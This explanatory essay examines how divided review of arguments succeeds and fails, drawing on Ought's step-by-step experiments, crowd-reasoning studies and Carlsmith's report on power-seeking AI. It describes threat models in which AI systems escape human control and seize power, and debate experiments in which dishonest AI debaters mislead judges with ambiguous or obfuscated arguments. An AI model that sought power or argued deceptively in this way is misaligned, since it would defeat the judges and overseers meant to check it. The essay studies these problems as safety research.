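When reviewers withdraw a statement, someone has to work out what else depended on it. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program that automates this, called a truth maintenance system. It records the statements from which another program directly inferred each conclusion. Each such record is called a justification, and a conclusion can have several.

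When a statement is withdrawn, the system finds every conclusion with a justification that includes it. A conclusion stays if it has another justification in which no statement has been withdrawn. Otherwise the system withdraws the conclusion too, then checks the conclusions that depend on it in the same way.

In the high-street case, withdrawing the traffic counts would make the system check sub-claim 1. If the neighbouring town's figures were also on record as a justification, sub-claim 1 would stay and the search would stop. Without those figures, the system would drop sub-claim 1 and then the main claim. It would mark the main claim as unsupported rather than false, and could restore it once the campaigners supplied better counts. In either case, it would leave the pollution readings and hospital records alone.

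Circular support can keep a claim accepted after its original evidence is gone. For example, a council report might cite a newspaper for the claim that closure reduces traffic, when the newspaper's source is the council report. A truth maintenance system therefore accepts a conclusion only if its support leads back to something outside the loop.

The system's weakness is that it depends on complete records. If the campaigners also used the counts to forecast admissions and nobody recorded the link, the forecast would remain in place after the withdrawal. Unrecorded links can also leave later papers relying on a retracted study.

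### How false alarms accumulate

Under the weakest-link rule, which the research organisation Ought used in experiments on divided arguments, one mistaken objection is enough to sink a sound claim. Suppose a claim has twenty sound sub-claims, each has one reviewer, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of wrongful rejection is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If three people review each sub-claim independently and the majority decides, the false-alarm rate for each sub-claim falls to 0.725%:

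$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

The chance of wrongful rejection is then about 13.5%.

Using a majority of three reviewers for each sub-claim also makes a rejection more informative. Suppose half the claims that reach the council are sound and the other half contain one fault each, which a reviewer catches 70% of the time. With one reviewer per sub-claim, the council rejects 64% of the sound claims and 89% of the faulty ones. Only 58% of the rejected claims are then faulty, compared with 50% if the council rejected claims at random. With majorities of three, 86% of the rejected claims are faulty.

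Deciding every sub-claim by a majority of three reviewers takes 60 reviews instead of 20. An option that needs fewer reviews is to send only the rejected sub-claims to two more reviewers, and to uphold the rejection if at least one of them agrees. For a sound claim, this adds about two reviews on average and cuts the chance of wrongful rejection to 9%. But nobody rechecks a faulty sub-claim that the first reviewer passed, so this procedure would catch a given fault 64% of the time, compared with 78% for majority decisions on every sub-claim.

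All these figures assume that reviewers raise false alarms independently. If they don't, the earlier bounds apply. With one reviewer per sub-claim, the chance of wrongful rejection could range from 5%, if all the false alarms fell on the same claims (perhaps the badly written ones), to 100%, if they never coincided.

### What clean checks prove

Reviewers may not have time to check every step. Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, one of them has a fatal flaw, and reviewers check 30 at random. They have a 30% chance of checking the flawed step. If they recognise the flaw 70% of the time when they check that step, they have a 21% chance of finding it.

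Finding no flaw in 30 of the 100 steps is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose the council initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one fatal flaw or none, and its checks never miss a flaw. Thirty checks that find nothing should then lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 41%. Spot checks are much better at exposing careless work. If five of the 100 steps were flawed, a random 30 would include at least one of them 84% of the time.

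How many errors remain after reviewers have found some? The mathematician George Pólya offered an estimate in the mid-1970s. Suppose two people proofread the same text, and one finds 12 errors and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second reader found half of the errors that the first reader found. If that reader also found half of all the errors, there must be 20. Together the two found 16, so 4 are still there. In general, if the readers find $a$ and $b$ errors and share $c$ of them,

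$$\text{total} \approx \frac{ab}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{still unfound} \approx \frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}$$

as Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, sets out. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the two readers had shared five errors instead of six, it would have been 24.

Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* assumes that readers work independently, that each has a fixed chance of noticing any error, and that noticing one error doesn't affect noticing another. The fixed chance is the least plausible assumption for peer review, since the BMJ's reviewers caught some planted errors far more often than others. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a related model can be extremely misleading when some misprints are easier to notice than others. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, built a combinatorial model to work out how well Pólya's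 estimate performs.

When some errors are harder for everyone to find, the estimate from Pólya's formula is best read as a minimum. Suppose a paper has ten obvious errors, which each of two readers finds 90% of the time, and thirty subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reader finds 12 errors, 8.4 of which the other also finds. The formula then estimates about 17 errors in total, with fewer than two still unfound. The paper actually has 40, and both readers have missed more than 24 of them.

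If piecemeal review assigns only one reviewer to each sub-claim, even this rough estimate is impossible, because no two people check the same material. To estimate how much the reviewers are missing, an editor has to assign some sub-claims to two of them.

### Six premises about AI

Carlsmith (2021) applies several of these rules in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which assesses the danger that people will build AI systems that escape their control and seize power. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. Its six premises, all about what happens by 2070, together imply an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

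Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review a draft. *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked them for rough probabilities, on the grounds that these are better than words like "plausible". One reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, gave his figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put similar questions to 21 superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting events.

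| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
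| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 1% |

The table shows that Soares and the superforecasters gave similar answers on the first two premises but were far apart on whether serious damage would follow and whether it would grow into a loss of human control. Further discussion should concentrate on those two questions. Comparing only the 69% and 1% figures would not have shown where they disagreed.

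Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the six sub-claims gives 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. As in the doctrinal paradox, both figures can accurately summarize the group's views.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that the premises are independent. Each probability is conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier premises are true. Multiplying conditional probabilities is always correct:

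$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The product can still underestimate the danger, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and would add a percentage point or two. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

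### Do many stages bias the answer downwards?

Soares objects that the method pushes the answer down. People who want to sound reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each of $n$ stages about 50%, the product is about $1/2^n$, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave Trump very little chance.

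People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. Suppose a candidate must clear six hurdles and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of clearing each one, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of clearing any given hurdle is 50%, so a careless forecaster multiplies six of these and gets 1.6%. The true chance is 27%, because a candidate who has cleared the first hurdle is probably strong and has an 82% chance of clearing the next.

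Carlsmith had anticipated much of this, warning in his report that people may treat premises as less correlated than they are and that the number of premises may affect the result. To test for this, he recast the argument as three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Soares's quick estimates rose from 69% with six premises to 77% with three.

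Carlsmith also restates the argument as a case for survival, in which any one of several things going right is enough. Soares replies that this only reverses the bias, because cautious answers now push the chance of survival up. He suggests an argument in which survival needs several things at once, such as 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Illustrative figures of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. In his inline replies, Carlsmith doubts that survival needs all three. For example, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem.

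His more general answer is that some claims do have many parts. Anyone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should multiply several small probabilities. Stating such a claim in one or two premises can hide how many things must happen for it to be true. If the stages share a common cause, he recommends making that cause a separate premise, as a forecaster could have done with Trump's skill as a campaigner.

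Soares has identified a real source of error, but the error comes from the numbers people supply, and guessing the final answer directly has biases too. A reviewer can at least split the claim in more than one way and treat a large change in the result as a warning. Carlsmith's result reached about 40% when he entered his high-end estimates, so reporting it to two decimal places would have implied far more precision than he had.

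### Calculating confidence in safety arguments

Engineers face the same problem when they must show that an aircraft or a reactor is safe. They often present a safety case, a structured argument from test results and analyses to the claim that the system is safe enough to use. Regulators want to know how much confidence each part adds. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but only 26 for a much less critical level, according to slides by the computer scientist John Rushby (2017). He asks what is lost by meeting fewer objectives, and how anyone could measure it.

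Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the main claim from confidence in its sub-claims. Some methods use networks of conditional probabilities, and others use systems that treat ignorance separately from doubt. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined these proposals for NASA (twelve, by Rushby's count). They knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results for working safety engineers. The inventors usually offered an example that produced a plausible number, rather than a controlled experiment or a check against historical cases.

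A plausible example is a weak test of a technique because its author can choose the inputs. Graydon and Holloway produced counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. Designers of later methods have tried to avoid such answers by using different rules for independent and dependent sub-claims, including worst-case bounds like those above. These rules cover how to combine the probabilities, but someone still has to supply a probability for each sub-claim and judge how much the sub-claims depend on one another.

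## How well do people judge one step seen on its own?

Dividing a claim among reviewers means that each has a smaller piece to check, sees less of the surrounding argument, and works alongside more people. These changes can help or hurt the review. An engineer who gets only the traffic counts has time to go through them line by line, but won't see the page of the hospital report that mentions roadworks on the high street in the second week.

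Most experiments on divided work change only one or two of the three. If people do better with smaller pieces while they can still see the whole argument, it doesn't follow that they could manage without the rest of it.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment on judges who had very little context. For each trial, an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a main claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Some of these claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree in which sub-claims supported the main claim and short quotations from the review supported each sub-claim. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose further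 quotations to rebut each step.

Each judge saw one step, without seeing the review, and gave a probability between 0% and 100%. For a lower step, the judge estimated how likely a sub-claim was to be true, given the quotations for and against it. For the top step, the judge saw the main claim, the sub-claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers using the weakest-link rule.

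Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgements. Of these, 1,552 were about the full two-level trees, which had about four steps each. Another 344 were about one-level trees, in which quotations supported the main claim directly. The other 826 came from people who saw only the main claim.

People who saw only the main claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when forced to choose between the two, they got 20 of the original 51 claims right. So if the judges of the trees did any better, it was because of the evidence, not because some claims sounded more plausible than others.

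They did do better. With two-level trees, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. That gave it a precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) of 0.91 and a recall (the share of true claims accepted) of 0.42. Its accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, was 0.69, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51.

Acceptance was good evidence that a claim was true, but rejection was much weaker evidence that it was false, since 14 of the 38 rejected claims were true. The weakest-link rule makes this likely because false alarms accumulate across steps. If a true claim with the average 4.2 steps is accepted 42% of the time, and steps fail independently, each sound step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim with twenty steps would be accepted less than 2% of the time.

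### How much the settings matter

Those results are flattering because Ought saw the data before choosing its rule for passing a step. A step passes if a chosen percentile of the judges' ratings exceeds a chosen threshold. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A lower percentile gives sceptical judges more weight.

The best results for two-level trees came from using the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. In effect, a single judge who gave any step less than about 23% could sink the whole claim. Converting Ought's published rates into numbers of claims shows what happened under other settings:

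| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% |

The third row looks like a reasonable choice for somebody who hadn't seen the data. Under that setting, the procedure accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, and with so few claims a gap of that size could easily be luck. (Ought's discussion of the errors lists nine false acceptances for this setting, although its published rates imply eight.)

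The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most statements, even most of those the experts considered false. Averaging the estimates would therefore let many bad steps through, while the most sceptical judge was more likely to have noticed a problem. As in the theory of group votes, rejecting a step on a single objection catches more faults but raises more false alarms.

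Relying on the most sceptical judge also puts steps with more judges at a disadvantage, because the lowest of ten estimates tends to be lower than the lowest of four. Some steps may therefore have failed only because more people looked at them. Ought lists the uneven numbers of judges among the experiment's flaws, along with the late choice of settings, and recommends deciding more of the design in advance next time.

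### Where the errors came from

Ought reviewed each mistake under the 25th-percentile setting and often found more than one cause. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked that evidence for part of a claim was missing. Eight of the nine also involved a step that was too complicated.

For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the film made political statements about Chinese history, and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the fault, which was in the top step. The second expert could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a reviewer has no reason to write about what someone else's argument will leave out.

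Lack of context caused a different kind of mistake. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who had read the whole review would have realised that they were immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. But the clues were spread across the review and rebuttals had room for only about 200 characters, so a judge who saw those quotations could reasonably accept the claim.

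There were also 12 false rejections. Ought says that mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of them, either in how they wrote the claims or in which sub-claims and quotations they chose. Six involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. For instance, one critic's paragraph conveyed a good opinion of a film by describing several scenes with obvious sympathy, but no single sentence in it would have convinced a judge.

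The answer key was also imperfect. On review, Ought decided that the truth of the main claim was debatable in five of the false rejections and three of the false acceptances. The experts may therefore be partly at fault for more than a third of the apparent errors.

### What the film reviews can establish

Ought's experiment gives some evidence that people can get useful information out of a step without seeing the rest of the argument. It can't show whether they judge better or worse than people who see everything, because no group of ordinary participants judged the main claim after reading the whole review. Such a group would probably have done much better, since a film review is short. The method is meant for arguments that are too long for one person to read, and nobody has an easy way to get correct answers for those to check the judgments against.

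The experiment also did not show that dividing an argument more finely helps. One-level trees, with settings chosen to suit them, had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Two-level trees scored slightly higher on all three, but the difference comes from a few claims. Some judges of the two-level trees also saw more text, since a top step could contain up to 400 characters of sub-claims, while a one-level judge had 200 characters of quotations.

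Ought's employees wrote the claims. They knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that suited a two-level tree, so the claims weren't a random sample. Many judges also worked on more than one step of the same tree. Ought excluded judgements from people who reported that this had given them extra information, but that relies on people noticing that it had.

CrowdIA, a system that North helped to develop at Virginia Tech, also gave each person only part of the information. It split the documents in a fictional investigation into "context slices" and passed the results from one group of online workers to the next. The crowds solved two mysteries and came within one step of solving a third. This is encouraging, but three mysteries are too few to show how often the method would work.

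### Smaller pieces with the context left in

Programmers review one another's changes before adding them to a program, which provides a natural way to test reviewing work in smaller pieces. A "tangled" change mixes several purposes, such as adding a feature and tidying up old code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers do better when somebody separates the purposes first.

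The researchers recruited 28 software developers and graduate students and randomly divided them into two groups of 14, balanced for experience. All the participants first practised on the program, a small Java version of an arcade game. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes, which gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised the code for all the enemies. The researchers had planted three defects. One group received the changes as a single package, and the other received them as two, one for the new behaviour and one for the reorganisation.

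| | One package | Two packages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of a possible 42) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Separating the changes didn't help reviewers find more defects. Only one of the 28 reviewers found the third defect, so both groups struggled with it. But the study was too small to rule out an effect. Based on the published averages and their spread, separation could plausibly have led reviewers to find from fewer than half as many defects to a quarter more.

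Reviewers with separate packages raised fewer false alarms than those with the combined package. One reviewer of the combined package complained that a variable was never used, when its purpose was to count repetitions and a comment in the code explained this. Di Biase and colleagues watched recordings of the participants' screens and noticed that those with separate packages looked up more of the surrounding code before commenting, which may explain the difference. If so, smaller pieces helped because reviewers used the extra attention to find more context, which Ought's judges couldn't do.

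However, the difference is only six false alarms versus one. The researchers ran six tests on defects, comments and timing without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if there were no real effects, six independent tests would have about a 17% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The finding is worth repeating with more people before anyone relies on it.

Every participant reviewed both changes and could open any file in the program. So this experiment is evidence about smaller pieces, but not about reviewers who see only one piece or about dividing the pieces among more people.

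### Adding up receipts and rating talks

Larger effects of smaller pieces have turned up in simpler work. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, paid 110 people online to do one of three tasks, both whole and split into what they call microtasks:

- Some added up the prices of ten items on a receipt, either all at once or one item at a time with a running total.
- Others sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained. In the split version, they compared two lines at a time and the software worked out the order.
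- The rest transcribed 30 seconds of an audiobook, either as one clip or as five.

Participants did both versions of their task, in random order, so differences in ability between people can't explain the results. They made fewer errors with the split versions (p < 0.001). In the researchers' statistical model, for example, the share of receipts with a wrong total fell from about 10% to 5%. The split versions took longer overall, but 77% of participants preferred them. When people weren't interrupted, splitting a receipt added about 42 seconds, because they had to type a running total after every item.

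Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra typing helped because people no longer had to keep the running total in their heads. A reviewer who had to write down the dates of each traffic count before judging the comparison might benefit in the same way and notice the school holiday.

But these tasks are much easier to divide than an argument. The price of one item on a receipt doesn't depend on another, and the answers can be combined by adding or sorting, without any judgement. Nobody in this experiment had to decide whether the pieces supported a conclusion, which is where Ought's judges had trouble. Each person also did all the pieces of a task alone, so the gains didn't come from having more people.

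Another way to divide a judgement is to keep the material whole and ask several questions about it. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) tested this in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material, and the study was a response to that refusal. Some people at scientific conventions gave each talk one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria.

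In four of the six sessions, people who used the five criteria agreed with one another more than people who gave an overall rating, and in three of those the difference was statistically significant. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't significant. Across both experiments, separate ratings varied less in 35 of 43 sessions.

Part of the improvement may come from combining five marks. If raters' whims affect each criterion separately, they partly cancel out in the total, which is also why a long exam measures a student more consistently than a single question. That consistency helps a funder who has to rank proposals. But raters can agree and still be wrong, and there was no correct score for a talk's quality to compare their marks with. Everyone in both groups had also attended the whole presentation. The study therefore supports asking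 about parts separately, but leaves open whether the people who answer need to have seen the whole.

### More people on the same problem

Some of the largest experiments on group reasoning came from CREATE, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It paid four academic teams to build software for reasoning in groups. The University of Melbourne team built SWARM, in which a team writes one report together. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, a core group does most of the analysis and writing, while other members review, comment on and edit it.

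In *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2022) used SWARM to compare teams of different sizes. They assigned 233 volunteers to teams of 5, 10, 15 or 21 people and gave the teams 48 hours to answer a set of problems and justify their answers. The problems included logic puzzles, probability questions and photographs whose locations the teams had to work out. Raters then read two justifications for the same problem and picked the better one, without knowing which answer was more accurate.

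The raters preferred justifications from larger teams. When they compared a team of 21 with a team of five, 218 online workers chose the larger team's justification 82% of the time, and six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning chose it 85% of the time. But the larger team didn't always have a clear advantage. The experts chose justifications from teams of 15 over those from teams of 10 only 52% of the time, barely above chance.

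Marcoci and colleagues had expected larger teams to do well because they are more likely to include somebody who knows the answer. For example, one photograph showed São Paulo, and a person who recognised the city's phone booths could convince everyone else with a link to a street view. In a divided review, that person might be checking something else and never see the photograph.

The comparison included only four 21-person teams and four five-person teams, so a few unusually able or lazy members could have affected it. Raters' preferences are also an imperfect measure of good reasoning. When one answer was more accurate than the other, the online workers picked its justification 68% of the time and the experts 78%. On one probability problem, which only 7% of answers got right, the experts picked the justification for the more accurate answer just 45% of the time.

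Still, 68% is respectable for people with no training who typically spent nine seconds on each comparison. Ought's judges had to give a single argument a numerical score, and they disagreed widely. Choosing the better of two arguments may be easier, but someone reviewing a paper usually has only one to judge.

### Splitting up the probabilities

BARD, another of the CREATE systems, comes closer to piecemeal review because it makes people break their reasoning into parts. Users build a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which facts affect others and a table of probabilities for each fact. The software then calculates what the network implies.

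*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a swimmer accused of doping. About 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test wrongly flags 2% of clean athletes and misses 5% of cheats. After one positive test, the chance that the swimmer cheated is 32%, and after a second it is 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she took a medicine that can also trigger the test, and the chance drops to 49%. People find this last kind of adjustment difficult. The software gets it right as long as users draw the correct arrows and enter the correct numbers.

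A BARD team goes through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing the relevant facts, drawing the arrows, entering the probabilities, trying out scenarios and writing a report. At each step, members must submit their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. This helps keep their errors independent, but every member works on every part of the problem.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compared such teams with people working alone. The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and another 58 to work individually with Google's office software. The participants worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers gave points for correct answers and for mentioning the relevant reasons. On the first problem, the teams averaged 7.4 points out of 13 and the individuals 3.5. The teams were ahead by 1.6 standard deviations of the individuals' scores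 on the first problem, 2.2 on the second and 1.4 on the third.

These effects are very large, but the design can't show what caused them, because the teams differed from the individuals in software and training as well as in having several members. A team could also submit its best member's report, so it would have tended to beat a typical individual even if its members had learned nothing from one another. About half of the participants in both groups dropped out before the end, although Korb and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this favoured the teams. IARPA's own, larger comparison of all four CREATE systems lost so many volunteers that it stopped early without usable results.

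In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) tested BARD without teamwork. Working alone in a laboratory, 29 people used a version of BARD for individuals and 30 others used a blank Word document. The BARD users earned 48% of the available points and the others 32%, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. So the software and its training can help a person who has no group. Some of the benefit probably came from having to consider each link separately and some from having a computer do the sums, but this comparison can't separate the two.

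In both trials, the problems gave participants the probabilities they needed. They had to work out how the facts fitted together, but they didn't have to judge how strongly a piece of evidence supported a statement, which was the whole task for Ought's judges. BARD's success is therefore a good argument for letting software combine reviewers' findings, but it provides hardly any evidence of how good those findings would be.

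These trials don't show whether working in teams helped. BARD's advantage was about twice as large with teams as with individuals, which Korb and colleagues take as some evidence that working together helps. But the advantage was larger because people without BARD did so much worse in the team trial, earning 17% of the available points compared with 32% in Cruz and colleagues' trial of individuals. The teams with BARD earned 41%, less than the 48% that Cruz and colleagues' individuals earned with the same kind of software. Neither comparison is fair, because the two trials recruited different people and Cruz and colleagues offered bonuses of up to £250 for good work. A fair comparison would need teams without BARD in the same trial, which Korb and colleagues didn't have the money to run.

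## Can every part pass while the whole is wrong?

The engineer, the chemist and the epidemiologist could each be right to approve their own sub-claim, and asthma admissions could still stay the same after the council closes the high street. This is the most serious objection to piecemeal review, because better reviewers wouldn't prevent it.

### The missing sub-claim

Suppose the closure takes 10,000 cars a day off the high street, and 9,000 of them now use Mill Road, past a primary school. All three sub-claims are still true. Closing the high street reduced traffic there, traffic caused most of the pollution there, and less pollution means fewer admissions. But the town has nearly as much exhaust as before, and more children breathe it. The campaigners needed a fourth sub-claim, that the traffic wouldn't move to other streets, but nobody reviewed it because they never wrote it down.

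Reviewers can best catch this error at the top step, the inference from the three sub-claims to the main claim. Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence, but reviewing the whole at once isn't a safe alternative, since most of Baxt's reviewers also missed a fault in the top step.

A better answer is to give the top step its own reviewer and its own question. In *Debate update* (2020), the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people argued over physics questions in front of a judge who knew less physics than they did. In each round the debaters broke their answers into smaller claims, then debated one of those claims. Dishonest debaters could make claims that were all true but misleading in combination. The honest debater had to pick one to dispute, but none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: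 given all these claims, which answer is better? The honest debater could dispute that instead.

The council could ask one reviewer to assume that all three sub-claims are true and look for reasons admissions might still not fall. A resident of Mill Road would think of one quickly, but an epidemiologist from another city might not. This task is harder than checking a traffic count because nobody can give the reviewer a list of what the campaigners left out.

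### Words that change meaning

Now suppose the roadside monitor measures nitrogen dioxide, while the hospital records show that admissions fell after a drop in fine particles. The campaigners call both "pollution". The chemist correctly confirms that traffic causes most of the nitrogen dioxide, and the epidemiologist correctly confirms that fewer particles mean fewer admissions. If most of the particles come from wood stoves, the two findings don't link traffic to admissions. Somebody reading the whole argument might notice, but the chemist and the epidemiologist never see each other's pages.

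Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their solution was cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has reached, so it can't tailor its answer. If it contradicts the debater, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

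Nobody can save a copy of a person, so for human debates Barnes and Christiano suggest bringing in a teammate who has read only as far as the original statement. More simply, a journal could ask the authors which pollutant they mean in each sub-claim before telling them about any objection.

### Evidence that bears on several parts at once

Some philosophers doubt that evidence can test one statement at a time. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that it can't in physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). One of his examples was Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. Physicists who thought that light consisted of particles had predicted that it would travel faster in water, but Foucault found that it travelled more slowly. Duhem argued that this result showed that at least one assumption behind the prediction was wrong, but not which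 one. The error could be in the particle hypothesis or in another assumption, such as how water attracts the particles.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He wrote that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", a view philosophers call holism. He added that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of the others.

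It is awkward for piecemeal review because a claim tree usually attaches each piece of evidence to one sub-claim. Suppose the council thinks that sub-claims 1 and 2 each have an 80% chance of being true, independently of each other. Then the monitor shows that pollution on the high street didn't fall during the trial closure. If the monitor works and nothing else changed, closure can't have reduced traffic while traffic was the main source of pollution. At least one of the two sub-claims is false. If the reading tells the council nothing more than that, the chance that sub-claim 1 is true falls to

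$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.44$$

and the same goes for sub-claim 2. The engineer and the chemist, each asked about one sub-claim, would both answer 44%. Multiplying their answers gives a 20% chance that both sub-claims are true, when the real chance is zero.

The council can avoid this by asking the chemist how likely sub-claim 2 is if sub-claim 1 is true. The answer is zero, which makes the product of the probabilities zero. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities work this way, and Barnes and Christiano adopted a similar rule for their debaters.

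Holism is therefore a good reason not to treat the parts as independent, but it doesn't make checking them pointless. The campaigners could save their case by blaming the monitor, as Quine says, but then they are claiming that the monitor is faulty, and the council can test that claim by putting a second monitor next to it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more practical doubt in his 2022 post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. He argues that people are bad at splitting hard problems into pieces that others can solve separately. One reason to agree is that splitting a problem well requires a fair understanding of it, which people lack when the problem is hard. Reviewers have an easier job than researchers here, because someone only has to divide an argument the campaigners have already made. But whoever draws the tree can include only the connections they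 know about, and the campaigners didn't think of Mill Road.

### A flaw nobody can locate

Extra questions and careful definitions don't help with what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, which worried them most. In this problem, a long argument leads to a conclusion that both debaters know is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to anyone who could find its prime factors. Suppose two debaters who don't know the factors are arguing about whether it has any, apart from itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and offers two sub-claims:

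1. It has no prime factor below a certain number, X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

These can't both be true, because the number does have factors. But the honest debater can't say which is false. (For this to work, "above X" has to mean between X and the square root of RSA-2048. The number is the product of two primes, one on either side of its square root, so if the second sub-claim covered everything above X, anyone could tell which of the two was false.)

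Finding the false sub-claim is as hard as factoring the number. Someone who could always find it could get the smaller factor in about a thousand answers by changing X to halve the range each time.

So the honest debater can say only that one of the sub-claims must be wrong, but not which one. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who looks at a few steps of each argument will probably find nothing wrong with either, because all the steps in the honest argument and almost all the steps in the dishonest one are correct.

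Adams and Levine's lottery had the same structure. If everyone knows that exactly one of an argument's 50 steps is wrong, but not which one, fifty reviewers could each approve a step with 98% confidence. The argument would then pass under the weakest-link rule despite the known mistake. Spot checks would usually miss the mistake too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could point out that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find mistakes in the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. A judge could also read the proof, since the simplest such test relies on Fermat's little theorem, which takes a few lines to prove.

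### Icebergs and train tracks

The physics debates, which included problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, were more worrying. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could produce an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They published several of the trees and saw no easy way to find the flaws except to look at every box in them. Even at the first few branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

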